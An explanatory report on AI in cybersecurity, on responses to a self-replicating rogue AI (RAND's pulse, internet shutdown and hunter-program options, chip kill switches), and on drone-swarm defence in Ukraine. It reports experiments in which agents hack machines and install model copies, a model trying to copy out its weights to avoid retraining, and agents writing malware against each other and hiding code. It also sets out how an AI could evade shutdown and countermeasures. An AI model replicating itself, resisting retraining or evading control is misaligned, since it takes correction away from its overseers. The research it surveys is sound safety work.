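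The seven finalists' systems examined 54 million lines of code. They found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per patch, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Each successful task cost about $152. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 22 flaws and patched 15 (DARPA, 2024). The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop notes that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java software but none of the six in C, an older language used for much basic software.

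Defenders have since found flaws in larger numbers. Mythos Preview reportedly helped identify 271 in the Firefox browser, according to Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026), although nobody disclosed how serious they were. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two British pilot schemes have used advanced models to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems. *When AI leaves the lab* concludes from the government's work that the choice of model mattered less than how the teams used it. The best results came from giving models narrow tasks in a structured process and having a human expert check anything important.

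Defenders can also get the best models first. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If developers keep their strongest systems away from attackers, defenders with access have roughly that long to find flaws before attackers can run a similar search. The NCSC expects open models as capable as Astra during 2027. Keeping dangerous abilities from attackers can also hinder defenders, as happened when commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate.

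Computing power should also favour an organisation defending its own network. A successful run costs $168, so a company could afford to attack a copy of its own network every week. It knows which machines matter and what normal traffic looks like, and it can fix the weaknesses it finds. According to *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, AI has helped defenders so far but may come to favour attackers, partly because the most capable models are becoming more expensive to run. This is plausible for organisations with many different systems to check, since an attacker can spend its whole budget on one of them.

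### Patches that nobody installs

Finding a flaw and writing a patch for it protects only those who install the patch. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* summarises what the NCSC learned from the 337 incidents it helped with in the year to August 2026. Most successful attacks used familiar weaknesses. Even intruders linked to foreign states often got in through flaws for which a patch existed but had not been installed in time. The AI use that the NCSC saw in real attacks did not create any new type of attack.

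This is partly encouraging, because known precautions still work. However, AI can reduce the time that organisations have to apply them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites 2017 research in which skilled people took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working attack. At that pace, an organisation that installed patches within two weeks was ahead of many attackers, but it would be far behind an AI system that did the same work overnight. Haigh now advises dealing with flaws within hours rather than days.

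Many organisations can't do that. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, energy companies and other critical industries still run old systems that their makers never intended to connect to the internet. These systems may be hard to patch or unable to run modern security software. The NCSC advises disconnecting old systems that nobody can check or patch, but this is difficult if they control a power station.

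Larger networks are also harder to defend. If a company has 1,000 exposed machines and each has a 99.9% chance of being up to date, there is still a 63% chance that at least one is not. An attacker with cheap AI agents can check all of them and needs only one success to get in. After that, the advantage partly shifts to the defender. An intruder who needs 32 steps to take over the network has to avoid notice at every step, because a defender who is watching may need to catch only one.

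Automation seems likely to widen the gap in security between organisations. A well-funded company with modern equipment and a security team on duty at night could become safer, while a small hospital with old machines and no such team would become less safe. The NCSC expects such a divide, which a single verdict on whether AI favours attack or defence would hide.

### When the defence does the damage

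On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a small, faulty update meant to help its security software recognise new attack techniques. The software runs deep inside Windows so that it can catch attackers early. The update supplied 21 pieces of data where the software expected 20, which crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate. These were fewer than 1% of Windows machines, yet airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Many of the computers crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to repair them one at a time.

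No attacker was involved in this failure. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program itself in stages, but it sent files of this kind to all customers at once to protect them quickly. Had it sent the file to 1% of them and waited an hour, it would have seen the crashes and spared nearly all the rest. It adopted staged releases after the failure. Waiting an hour each time delays every new protection for the other 99%. That delay matters against attackers who take half an hour to reach a second machine, but the harm is small compared with days of repairs on millions of computers.

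An attacker can also provoke a defence into doing harm. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so a stranger who cannot guess the password can still keep the owner out. Software that isolates suspicious machines has the same weakness on a larger scale. Somebody who wanted to stop a hospital from working might find it easier to make its computers look infected than to infect them. The NCSC has a plan for AI agents that would defend the UK's networks in real time. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout supports the plan but warns that in medical, industrial and public systems, the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as an attack.

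One remedy is to limit what the software may do without human approval. In a company with 10,000 computers, the defences might isolate up to 100 an hour on their own and then have to call a person. A false alarm or a provocation could then disable only 1% of the computers in the first hour. A real attack could spread faster than the cap allowed the defences to respond, but reaching the cap would be a strong sign that something serious was happening. Critical servers could have a stricter limit, or the software could restrict what they connect to without shutting them down.

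### Pauses set by rule

Stock exchanges have long used automatic pauses. In the United States, trading in shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, trading stops for the day. The rule took effect four times in March 2020. Nobody had to decide during a panic whether the fall was serious enough to stop trading, and nobody could be blamed for stopping it. Traders knew in advance when trading would stop and for how long.

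The design details of automatic trading halts matter. In January 2016 China began pausing stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closing the market for the day after a 7% fall. The thresholds were so close together that investors hurried to sell before trading stopped, which pushed prices down towards the second one. The market closed early twice in four days, and the authorities suspended the rule.

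A rule for automatically disconnecting networks would be harder to make work than one for halting trading, because an attacker who knew the threshold could stay just below it or cross it on purpose. A trading halt also stops everyone at once, whereas a company that disconnects its systems stops its own business and leaves an outside attacker free to continue elsewhere. An exchange can safely reopen after 15 minutes because the pause is meant to give people time to think, but if a network reconnected automatically after 15 minutes, an intruder still hidden inside it could wait out the pause.

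## What could be done against a hostile AI that had already spread worldwide?

Disconnecting a network or switching off a server can stop an AI system that runs in one place, but if the system had copied itself onto thousands of machines in dozens of countries, the other copies would keep running. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an off switch works only if people notice the danger in time, can reach the machines, and can stop them without causing something worse. All three conditions could fail at once, because most of the machines would belong to strangers abroad and some might be running hospitals or power stations.

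Nobody has had to deal with such a system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own machines, so OpenAI could shut them down.

Researchers call the harder case rogue replication, after a threat model that Clymer, Wijk and Barnes published at METR in November 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises the threat as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. The resources are mainly computers to run on and money to rent them. No single company would own all the agents' machines, so none could switch them all off.

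### Can AI systems copy themselves yet?

AISI tests the necessary skills with a set of tasks called RepliBench, which includes buying computing time from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that banks require. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at getting money and computing time but struggled to install themselves on a new machine and keep their access to it. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

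Five months later, Air and colleagues at the US group Palisade Research tested the installation step directly. They told an AI agent to break into a second machine, where they had left one easy security flaw, and set up a working copy of a model there. The agent had to copy the model's weights, the large file of numbers that training produces, and the software that runs it. The table shows how often this worked, excluding runs in which the model refused.

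| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | — | 33% |

Only the last of these models copied itself. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed a larger Qwen model that anyone can download. To copy itself, Claude or GPT would first have to steal its weights from its developer. GPT-5.4 also refused the task in more than half of its runs.

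In one experiment, researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, and the copies spread to Finland and then India, using a different flaw each time. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped the experiment.

Palisade also built a simulator that extends its results to an unlimited supply of similar targets. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in it within 12 hours, which means the number doubled about every 53 minutes. At that rate, defenders who noticed the spread at 100 copies would have about nine hours before there were 100,000, whereas Hugging Face needed about two and a half days to cut off its intruders.

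Outside the test, the supply of suitable targets is limited. The test machines had no defences, and each needed a powerful graphics chip, which few internet-facing servers have. Air and colleagues also gave their agents the targets' addresses, and they expect finding suitable machines to be the main obstacle in practice.

There is much less evidence that a copy could sustain itself. Air and colleagues counted a run as a success once the new copy answered a query, so their test does not show whether it could last for weeks on a machine whose owner might notice that the graphics chip was in use. AISI says that even a perfect RepliBench score would not mean that a model would try to replicate, and it has reported no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which other researchers provoked attempts. Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its weights in 35%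 to 80% of trials after training on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests.

The outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using self-replicating AI agents than about an AI system getting out of control on its own. Criminals might be easier to find than a rogue AI, but arresting them would not shut down copies that could now run without them.

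### Nuclear explosions in space

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the US research institute RAND, Vermeer (2025) asked what the United States could do alone and at short notice. He assumed that the AI had spread around the world or soon would, that it threatened an imminent catastrophe, and that it could keep its machines running without human help. He examined three measures that might reach the whole world in time, the most drastic of which is an electromagnetic pulse.

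A nuclear explosion at very high altitude sends an electromagnetic pulse to the ground, where it induces high voltages in anything that conducts electricity. The field can reach 50,000 volts per metre, which would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire. That may be enough to destroy the small components connected to it. A bigger bomb strengthens the field only a little, because the field levels off at about this strength.

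A nuclear weapon has to explode less than about 100 km up to produce a full-strength electromagnetic pulse. The pulse then reaches more than a million square kilometres, but over most of that area it has less than half its peak strength. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of South Korea, receive more than three quarters of the peak. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, a tenth of the world's land about 150, and all of the world's land about 1,500. The atmosphere would have to recover between explosions, and nobody knows how long that takes.

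Even a full-strength pulse might not destroy the right machines. Windowless metal walls reduce the field to a tenth, which would cut the 500 volts to 50, and many devices have some built-in protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks nobody could know the effect without setting off a weapon. The United States set one off in 1962, in the Starfish Prime test, and the pulse put out a few hundred streetlights in Hawaii, more than 1,000 km away. But few machines then contained microchips, so the test is weak evidence of what a pulse would do to a modern data centre.

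Long wires collect more of the energy than short ones, so the pulse could easily do more damage to the electricity grid than to servers inside a thick-walled building. Losing the grid would hurt both the AI and everyone trying to fight it, and Vermeer would want to be sure that it hurt the AI more. If the AI survived on shielded machines or came back from stored copies, people would have wrecked their own power, telephones and computers just when they needed them.

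Other nuclear powers would also have to refrain from retaliating. Explosions above their territory would look like the start of a nuclear attack. The United States could explain its purpose beforehand, but that would take time, and the others would have to believe it. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all these conditions would hold. If the United States knew where the AI was running, it could cut the power there and do far less harm. A pulse over a wide area makes sense only if nobody knows where the copies are, which is also when it would require the most explosions.

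### Shutting down the internet

Shutting down the internet would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself and to keep existing copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

| Method | What the United States would need | How the AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Control of nearly all the largest network operators at once, most of them probably abroad | Routes through smaller or private networks |
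| Domain names | Control of the 12 organisations that run the root servers, nine of them American | Numerical addresses and stored records |
| Physical disconnection | Access to the main sites among more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables | Satellites, private cables and links within countries |

In the first method, the largest network operators would all stop announcing which addresses their networks can reach. Internet traffic follows these announcements, so withdrawing them all at once would make nearly the whole internet unreachable. However, monitoring systems would detect a disruption on that scale, and many networks would probably reverse it automatically.

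The domain name system translates the names of websites into numerical addresses. Vermeer thinks it might be the easier target, since the three root operators outside the United States are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, which is long enough for 27 doublings in Palisade's simulator. An AI system could also use numerical addresses directly, since the names exist for people's convenience.

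Physical disconnection would be the most robust method, but Vermeer thinks cutting every link in time is impossible. Traffic is concentrated enough that closing the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and disabling key groups of cables would probably disrupt most of it. Only one of the five large exchange points he names is in the United States. The others are in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam and London, so the United States could not really do this alone.

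Vermeer objects that this method would slow the traffic rather than stop it, but slower traffic could lengthen the AI's doubling time. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests takes up about 119 gigabytes. Sending it takes more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits a second, and 26 hours at 10 megabits a second. If every copy had to travel at the slower speed, ten doublings would take about 11 days instead of nine hours. The added delay would be shorter for a smaller model, or for one already inside data centres and able to spread over their fast internal links.

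None of the three methods would switch off any copies of the AI. In Palisade's experiment, each copy ran on its own machine and needed nothing from outside once installed. Defenders would still have to eradicate the copies, without the internet to coordinate the work or distribute patches. Banks, traffic control and many industrial systems would also lose their connections.

### Programs that fight the rogue AI

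Vermeer's third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some would only compete with it for computing power. These "digital vermin", an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and keep the processors busy with useless calculations. They would have to adapt faster than the rogue AI could remove them. Vermeer would prefer them to have an off switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

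Vermeer calls the other kind of program hunter/killer AI. These programs would break into infected machines and delete the rogue AI. They would have to be good enough at hacking to get in, strong enough to beat an opponent that adapts, and still obedient to people. Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements conflict. Safeguards may cause a program to lose to a rogue AI that has none, but without them the program could become a second rogue AI. Hunter/killer programs would have a large advantage in computing power, because their owners could give them whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to run on whatever machines it could find.

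In August 2003 somebody released a much simpler program of this kind, a worm called Welchia, which deleted the Blaster worm from Windows computers and tried to install the patch that would keep it out. Welchia did what its author had programmed it to do but still caused a lot of damage. As it searched for more machines to clean, it flooded networks with traffic and disrupted check-in at Air Canada.

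Current AI agents can also fight over a machine without anyone asking them to, so making a program aggressive enough may be the easy part. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a test in which several agents, unaware of one another, had to convert the same software into different programming languages on one shared machine. Within four hours they had written self-replicating malware to attack each other. They also shut down one another's programs and tried to hide their malicious code.

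Vermeer's study suggests sending in such hunter programs first, then shutting down the internet, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. Gruetzemacher, a peer reviewer of that study, prefers to contain the AI first and use the hunters afterwards. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), he argues that direct action against the computers, networks and power a rogue AI needs can cut them off faster than hunters can. Hunters released first would be chasing an AI that was still multiplying, but if defenders shut down the network first, the hunters could not travel over it.

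Defenders could avoid that problem by installing the hunters on many machines beforehand, with the owners' consent, as with antivirus software. But a fault in such a program could disable all those machines at once, as CrowdStrike's update did in 2024, and a program able to fight a rogue AI could do more damage than crashing them.

### Vermeer's conclusions and their limits

Vermeer concluded that the existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide, though he rates defensive AI as somewhat more promising than the other two. He also concluded that countries that had planned together would have better options than any one of them acting alone in a hurry. Because there may be no way to stop such an AI once it has spread, he considers it all the more important to prevent the spread. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes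 a RAND exercise that examined the American side of such a crisis.

He calls the analysis preliminary, and he deliberately limited its scope. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and non-technical ones, such as deterring or persuading the AI. He also dropped missile strikes and microwave weapons after a brief look, because they would be hard to use on a global scale.

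His pessimism depends a good deal on his choice of a strong AI as the opponent. For both routing and domain names, he most doubts the assumption that the AI could not find another way to communicate. A weaker system might well fail to find one. In some of Palisade's runs, the agents fetched the model's weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine they were on, and they could not have done that during an internet shutdown. But a government would be very unlikely to shut down the internet to stop a weak system, and the stronger the AI is, the less likely a shutdown is to work.

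Gruetzemacher proposes that a measure becomes worth using when the incident is doing about as much damage as the measure itself would do. He sorts responses into three classes. The mildest affects a single facility at most, the next restricts networks or shuts down whole groups of data centres, and the most severe turns off power and production, harming perhaps billions of people. The rule is sensible but hard to apply to a threat that grows exponentially. If officials wait until the damage matches the harm a shutdown would do, they may have only one or two doublings left. To act sooner, they would have to compare that harm with the damage they expect from the incident, which requires confidence in a forecast.

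### Switching off data centres

The local measures that Vermeer set aside look more useful than his global ones, at least early on. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that if a rogue AI is confined to data centres, shutting them down is technically fairly straightforward. Shutting down an AI that had spread to personal computers would be much harder, because defenders would first have to find out which machines it was running on. The paper says this could be effectively impossible.

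A very capable rogue AI would have fewer places to hide than a mediocre one, because larger models need more hardware. The bigger Qwen model in Palisade's tests needs two high-end data-centre chips, while Qwen3.6-27B needs one and may run on a powerful home computer. The most capable models can need far more, and large groups of such chips could be traced through their owners, power supplies and electricity bills. This advantage may not last, because small models are improving quickly. On Palisade's task, Qwen3.6-27B already did as well as GPT-5.4.

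A data centre can also be restarted after a shutdown, so officials could act on weaker evidence than they would need for a nuclear explosion. The shutdown would still interrupt every customer's work there. The company that rents out the machines can often act more precisely, as Modal did in the Hugging Face case, but it has to know which machine to lock. A data centre in an unfriendly country might not cooperate.

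Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable system has escaped but before it has set up spare copies. Switching off a few buildings could stop it during that period. Once the system has spread to many small machines, closing a data centre removes only the copies there, although those may well be the most capable.

### Dividing the network

Network segmentation means putting barriers between parts of a network so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest. Companies do it routinely, and a government can do something similar to a whole country. In January 2011, Egypt's main internet providers withdrew nearly all their routes in less than an hour. The outage lasted about five days and cost around $90 million, by an OECD estimate. A large country with many more major providers than Egypt's handful would find this harder, but its government would at least be dealing with companies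 on its own territory.

Against a worldwide AI, barriers between sections would mainly let defenders clean one section at a time without new copies arriving from the others. They would do little against copies already inside a section. A clean section could reconnect to its neighbours once they were clean too. The method works only if the barriers hold until the slowest section has been cleaned, and if defenders can tell when a section is clean.

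Gruetzemacher would automate some of these barriers. He distinguishes accidents, such as AI systems interacting too fast for anyone to follow, from attacks by an AI that deliberately resists control. An accident may stop once the systems can no longer reach one another, so for accidents he recommends automatic circuit breakers designed to disconnect if they fail. For attacks, he wants people to authorise each step and keep it in force until they have checked that the threat is gone. Defenders may not know in the first hours which they are facing.

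### Switches built into chips

If defenders could shut down the chips the AI was running on, they would not have to find its copies. Each chip could require a digital permit that expired every few days and carried a cryptographic signature only the issuer could produce. If the issuer stopped renewing the permits, the chips would shut down wherever they were. Gruetzemacher suggests a similar rule for autonomous robots, enforced in hardware so that software could not override it. He also wants power stations to have physical shutdown controls that a cyberattack cannot disable.

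These proposals build on another RAND paper, in which Vermeer and Heitzenrater look for defences based on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system could not get round. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* replies to a RAND paper on protecting infrastructure in this way. It points out that such defences, if they worked, would also help against people who deliberately misuse an obedient AI system.

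If permits last a week, a rogue AI could keep running for up to a week after the issuer stops renewing them. Shorter permits would reduce that delay, but if they last only an hour, a fault at the issuer could stop every chip in the scheme within the hour, including the defenders' chips. Whoever controlled the permits would also have great power over everyone else's computers, so a rogue AI would have a strong reason to break into the issuer. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said in August 2025 that its chips do not and should not have kill switches, because they would help hackers. Even if manufacturers started adding kill switches, the millions of chips already in use would still lack them.

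### Knowing that it is gone

Gruetzemacher warns that if defenders lift the restrictions too early, the AI may return having learned from its first attempt. He worries that it might leave dormant pieces of itself on ordinary people's devices, along with a small program that waits for signs that life is returning to normal. Monitoring for unusual activity would not find the pieces while they were dormant.

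A rogue AI would also be harder to eradicate if it began as a model that anyone can download. Even if defenders deleted every running copy, the weights would remain on many private disks where people had stored them legitimately, and anyone with a copy could start the model again with the same instructions. Defenders would be in a stronger position against a model that had never been public, because every copy outside the developer's servers would be a stolen one.

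Gruetzemacher suggests restarting machines in a restricted "safe mode" while defenders check them. Governments could also restore electricity but leave the networks off, or replace the computers and network equipment altogether. He considers replacement the surest method but doubts that anyone would choose it unless the disaster had come close to ending civilisation. A surviving rogue AI would probably stay quiet, and after weeks of silence the pressure to reconnect everything would be very strong.

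### Bargaining with it

Little work exists on negotiating with a rogue AI. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* imagines a network of agents that has escaped from its developer, and treats kill switches as leverage over it. The threat of a shutdown works only if the AI wants to survive and believes people would carry it out. It would have good reason to doubt that if a shutdown would also starve cities. Gruetzemacher argues that backup power and stocks of food and medicine would make the threat more credible, because a society that could survive a shutdown is more likely to order one.

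Promises would be harder to make than threats. People could not check that every copy of the AI was keeping to an agreement or that none lay dormant. The AI could not be sure that the next government would honour the terms, or that another country would not attack it anyway. Talking to it would also be risky, since it might deceive or persuade the people containing it.

The timing of any talks would matter as much as the terms. If the AI were still doubling every 53 minutes, an afternoon of negotiation would leave the defenders facing about 50 times as many copies. Once they had contained it, they could talk for longer, though each extra day of talks would add to the harm from the shutdown.

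## What does defence against drone swarms show about physical attacks?

Nobody has had to fight an AI system spread across the world. The best available evidence on stopping a physical attack by machines once it has begun comes from Ukraine's armed forces, who fight thousands of hostile drones every week. This evidence is limited because people still control or program most of the drones, and nearly all the figures come from the defenders.

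### How autonomous the drones are

Most of the attack drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024 need a pilot to steer them by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, counted nearly 2 million drones in that year's contracts, of which only about 10,000 definitely used AI guidance (Breaking Defense, 2025). After a pilot chooses the target, this guidance steers the drone for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, or about 3 to 33 seconds at 30 metres a second.

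This autonomous final approach has since become common. According to the newsletter Trench Art, it spread to Ukraine's short-range explosive drones in 2025 and to its mid-range ones in 2026. Russia's long-range, Iranian-designed Shahed drones usually need no pilot either, but they fly to a location programmed before launch.

A few drones apparently choose their own targets. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found no antennas for contact with an operator, but they found a small Nvidia computer holding pictures of the terrain and code for recognising certain kinds of target. An operator had apparently sent the drone to the petrol station and left it to choose a target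 there, such as a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded short of its target. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own, but the rest of the technical evidence comes from the Ukrainian side.

Ukraine has been moving the same way. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports a drone developer's claim that ten Ukrainian drones hunted and killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in 2024. The government has not confirmed the claim. The article also reports that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. That is hard to reconcile with a former Ukrainian defence minister's account of tests in Crimea of drones that select targets.

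Strictly, a swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) says this coordination depends largely on AI to divide up targets and tasks. The Russian company Kronshtadt has advertised swarms since 2021, but CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used them in the field. The closest example it found was the V2U, a Russian drone that probably selects its own targets and seems to keep formation using visual markings. Most of what the news calls swarms are simply many drones arriving together, which is already enough to overwhelm a defence.

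### From sensor to shot

To shoot down a drone, defenders have to sense it, classify it as hostile, assign a weapon to it, fire, and check whether the shot worked. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025) describes detection as often the hardest step. Most air defence radars are designed to find fast, high-flying jets, so small, slow drones near the ground are easy to miss or to confuse with clutter.

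No single type of sensor is enough. Ukraine has put microphones on mobile phone masts to listen for the engines of Shahed drones, which is cheap but gives only a rough position. Radar gives a precise position but reveals its own location. Cameras help to identify a drone, except in fog. Usually a cheap sensor directs a better one towards something suspicious, and the second check weeds out false alarms before anyone fires. Telling friendly drones from hostile ones is especially hard in Ukraine because both sides fly the same commercial models.

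Assigning weapons to targets becomes a problem when there are many drones, because four guns all firing at the nearest one may do no better than a single gun. Pandey and Muniraj (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*, propose ranking attackers by how soon each will arrive and how certain the sensor data is. Their method also limits how often a defender may switch targets, since constant switching wastes time. They prove that the defenders will make their first capture within a finite time of detecting the swarm, but a defence against fifty drones depends on the time to the last capture.

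### Fifty drones and one gun

Suppose a sensor detects a swarm of 50 drones 2 km away, flying at 30 metres a second. They will arrive in about 67 seconds. A gun that never misses but needs 5 seconds for each target can shoot down 13 in that time, and the other 37 will get through.

More generally, the number of drones that the defenders can engage is

$K = m \times \dfrac{R/v - d}{s}$

where $m$ is the number of weapons, $R$ the distance at which they can start, $v$ the drones' speed, $d$ any delay before the first shot and $s$ the time each target takes. (The result for each weapon has to be rounded down.) The table changes one thing at a time.

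| Change to the example | Drones stopped | Drones that get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 37 |
| Detecting and firing from 4 km | 26 | 24 |
| Four guns, each with its own targets | 50 | 0 |
| 20 seconds to confirm and approve | 9 | 41 |
| Drones twice as fast | 6 | 44 |
| An area weapon that disables 90% at once | 45 | 5 |

Detecting the swarm at 4 km doubles the number of drones stopped only if the gun can reach that far. A gun with a range of 2 km would still stop 13, but the crew would have an extra minute to confirm the alarm and get approval, so the 20-second delay would not reduce that number.

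The gun can stop 13 drones, and every additional drone gets through. Because of this saturation problem, its interception rate is 100% against 13 drones, 26% against 50 and 13% against 100. A rate measured in a small attack is therefore a poor guide to the rate in a large one. Small attacks can also succeed. When two drones attacked al-Asad airbase in Iraq in October 2023, US forces shot one down and damaged the other, which still got through and injured several soldiers.

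### What each weapon needs

| Weapon | What it needs | What defeats it | Cost per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | A radio link or satellite navigation signal to disrupt | Autonomous guidance, fibre-optic cables, radios that hop between frequencies | Almost nothing |
| Guns | Precise aiming, plenty of ammunition | Numbers, and targets out of their short range | Low |
| Interceptor drones | Early warning, and more speed than the target | Faster drones | In Ukraine, often no more than the target's price |
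| Lasers | Power, cooling, and time on each target | Fog, dust, humidity, many drones at once | Very low after an expensive purchase |
| High-power microwaves | Power, and drones within a few kilometres | Drones that stay out of range | Very low after an expensive purchase |

Missiles reach much farther than any of these, but Pettyjohn and Campbell put even short-range ones at $450,000 to $1 million each. A basic Molniya, a Russian front-line drone, cost about $1,500 in May 2026, according to a Ukrainian expert cited in Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026). One missile therefore costs at least 300 times as much as the drone. Firing one can still make sense if the drone is about to hit an aircraft, but not hundreds of times a month. Over shorter distances, guided rockets costing under $20,000 can replace missiles.

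The number of interceptors a defender can build matters as much as their price. Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* gives the example of a defender who builds 1,000 missiles a month, each 95% likely to hit, against an enemy who can fly 5,000 drone sorties. About 4,050 drones would get through. If the defender built 5,000 cheap interceptors instead, each 60% likely to hit, about 2,000 would get through.

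Interceptor drones come closest to filling that role. In February 2026 a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman said that they accounted for a third of the drones shot down (UNN, *Ukrainian interceptors destroy every third enemy drone*). Later that year, interceptor crews told the BBC that some Shahed drones had become too fast for them.

A laser has to stay on one drone until it fails before moving to the next, so, like a gun, it can stop only a limited number in the time available. Britain's Ministry of Defence said in November 2025 that its DragonFire laser had shot down drones flying at up to 650 km/h in trials, for about £10 a shot. That figure excludes the price of the laser and comes from the government that is buying it.

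Microwave weapons are the main hope against large swarms because one pulse can damage the electronics of many drones. The American manufacturer Epirus (2025) says that its Leonidas system disabled all 61 drones flown against it in a demonstration that August, 49 of them with a single pulse. Military observers attended, as did Axios, which said it was the only news outlet invited. The result is still a manufacturer's claim, and the pulse that disabled 49 drones counts as a single test. Pettyjohn and Campbell criticise the US military for judging such prototypes against unrealistic copies of enemy drones and with crude tests of electromagnetic weapons. They also warn that the weapon is a last line of defence, because if it fails, the drones are too close for anyone to try something else.

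The cost per target of such a weapon depends on how often someone attacks it. Unmanned Airspace's *Epirus’ Leonidas defeats 49-drone swarm with one electromagnetic burst* reports a US Army contract worth about $43.6 million that includes two systems. If the systems account for the whole price, each costs about $22 million. A system that stops 1,000 drones in its lifetime would then cost about $22,000 per drone, roughly the price of a rocket, while one that stops only 50 would cost about $440,000 per drone, nearly as much as a missile.

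### Why jamming is losing its value

Jamming is attractive because it costs little per drone and needs no ammunition. It breaks the link between a drone and its pilot, or drowns out the satellite signals the drone uses to navigate. A drone that steers itself over the last kilometre no longer needs its pilot when it comes within range of a 500-metre jammer. The Zaporizhzhia drone had no link to a pilot, and it could navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures.

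Most soldiers on both sides carry small receivers that warn them of a drone by picking up its radio signals, and more elaborate ones can locate the pilot. Neither works on a drone that emits no radio signals. Such a drone may also leave no operator's log or video feed, which will probably make it harder to establish who was responsible for an attack, according to Small Wars Journal.

Autonomous drones have their own weaknesses. A drone that relies on a camera can lose its target in smoke or mistake a decoy for it, and the one in Zaporizhzhia could not cope with a building. These weaknesses give defenders a chance to make a drone miss, but stopping it increasingly requires physically hitting it, which takes seconds and ammunition that jamming used to save.

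### What Ukraine's figures show

The table gives some recent counts by the General Staff of Ukraine's armed forces. "Stopped" can include drones that electronic warfare sent astray.

| Period in 2026 | Type of drone | Launched | Stopped | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | Long-range Shaheds | 6,473 | 4,859 | 75% |
| 29 October–4 November | Front-line Lancets and Molniyas | 7,947 | 7,225 | 91% |
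| 22–28 November | Jet-powered Shaheds | 1,126 | 871 | 77% |
| 22–28 November | Slower Shaheds and decoys | About 790 | About 710 | 91% |

Nobody outside the Ukrainian military has checked these totals. The General Staff's count of front-line drones covers only one week and doesn't break down how its forces stopped them. UNN's *Ukraine intercepts up to 99% of Russian attack drones* quotes an aviation expert who put the rate for conventional long-range drones at 95% to 99%, above the 89% that the General Staff gave for October. Ukraine wants to reassure its public, but it also wants its allies to send more missiles, so it has reasons both to overstate and to understate its success.

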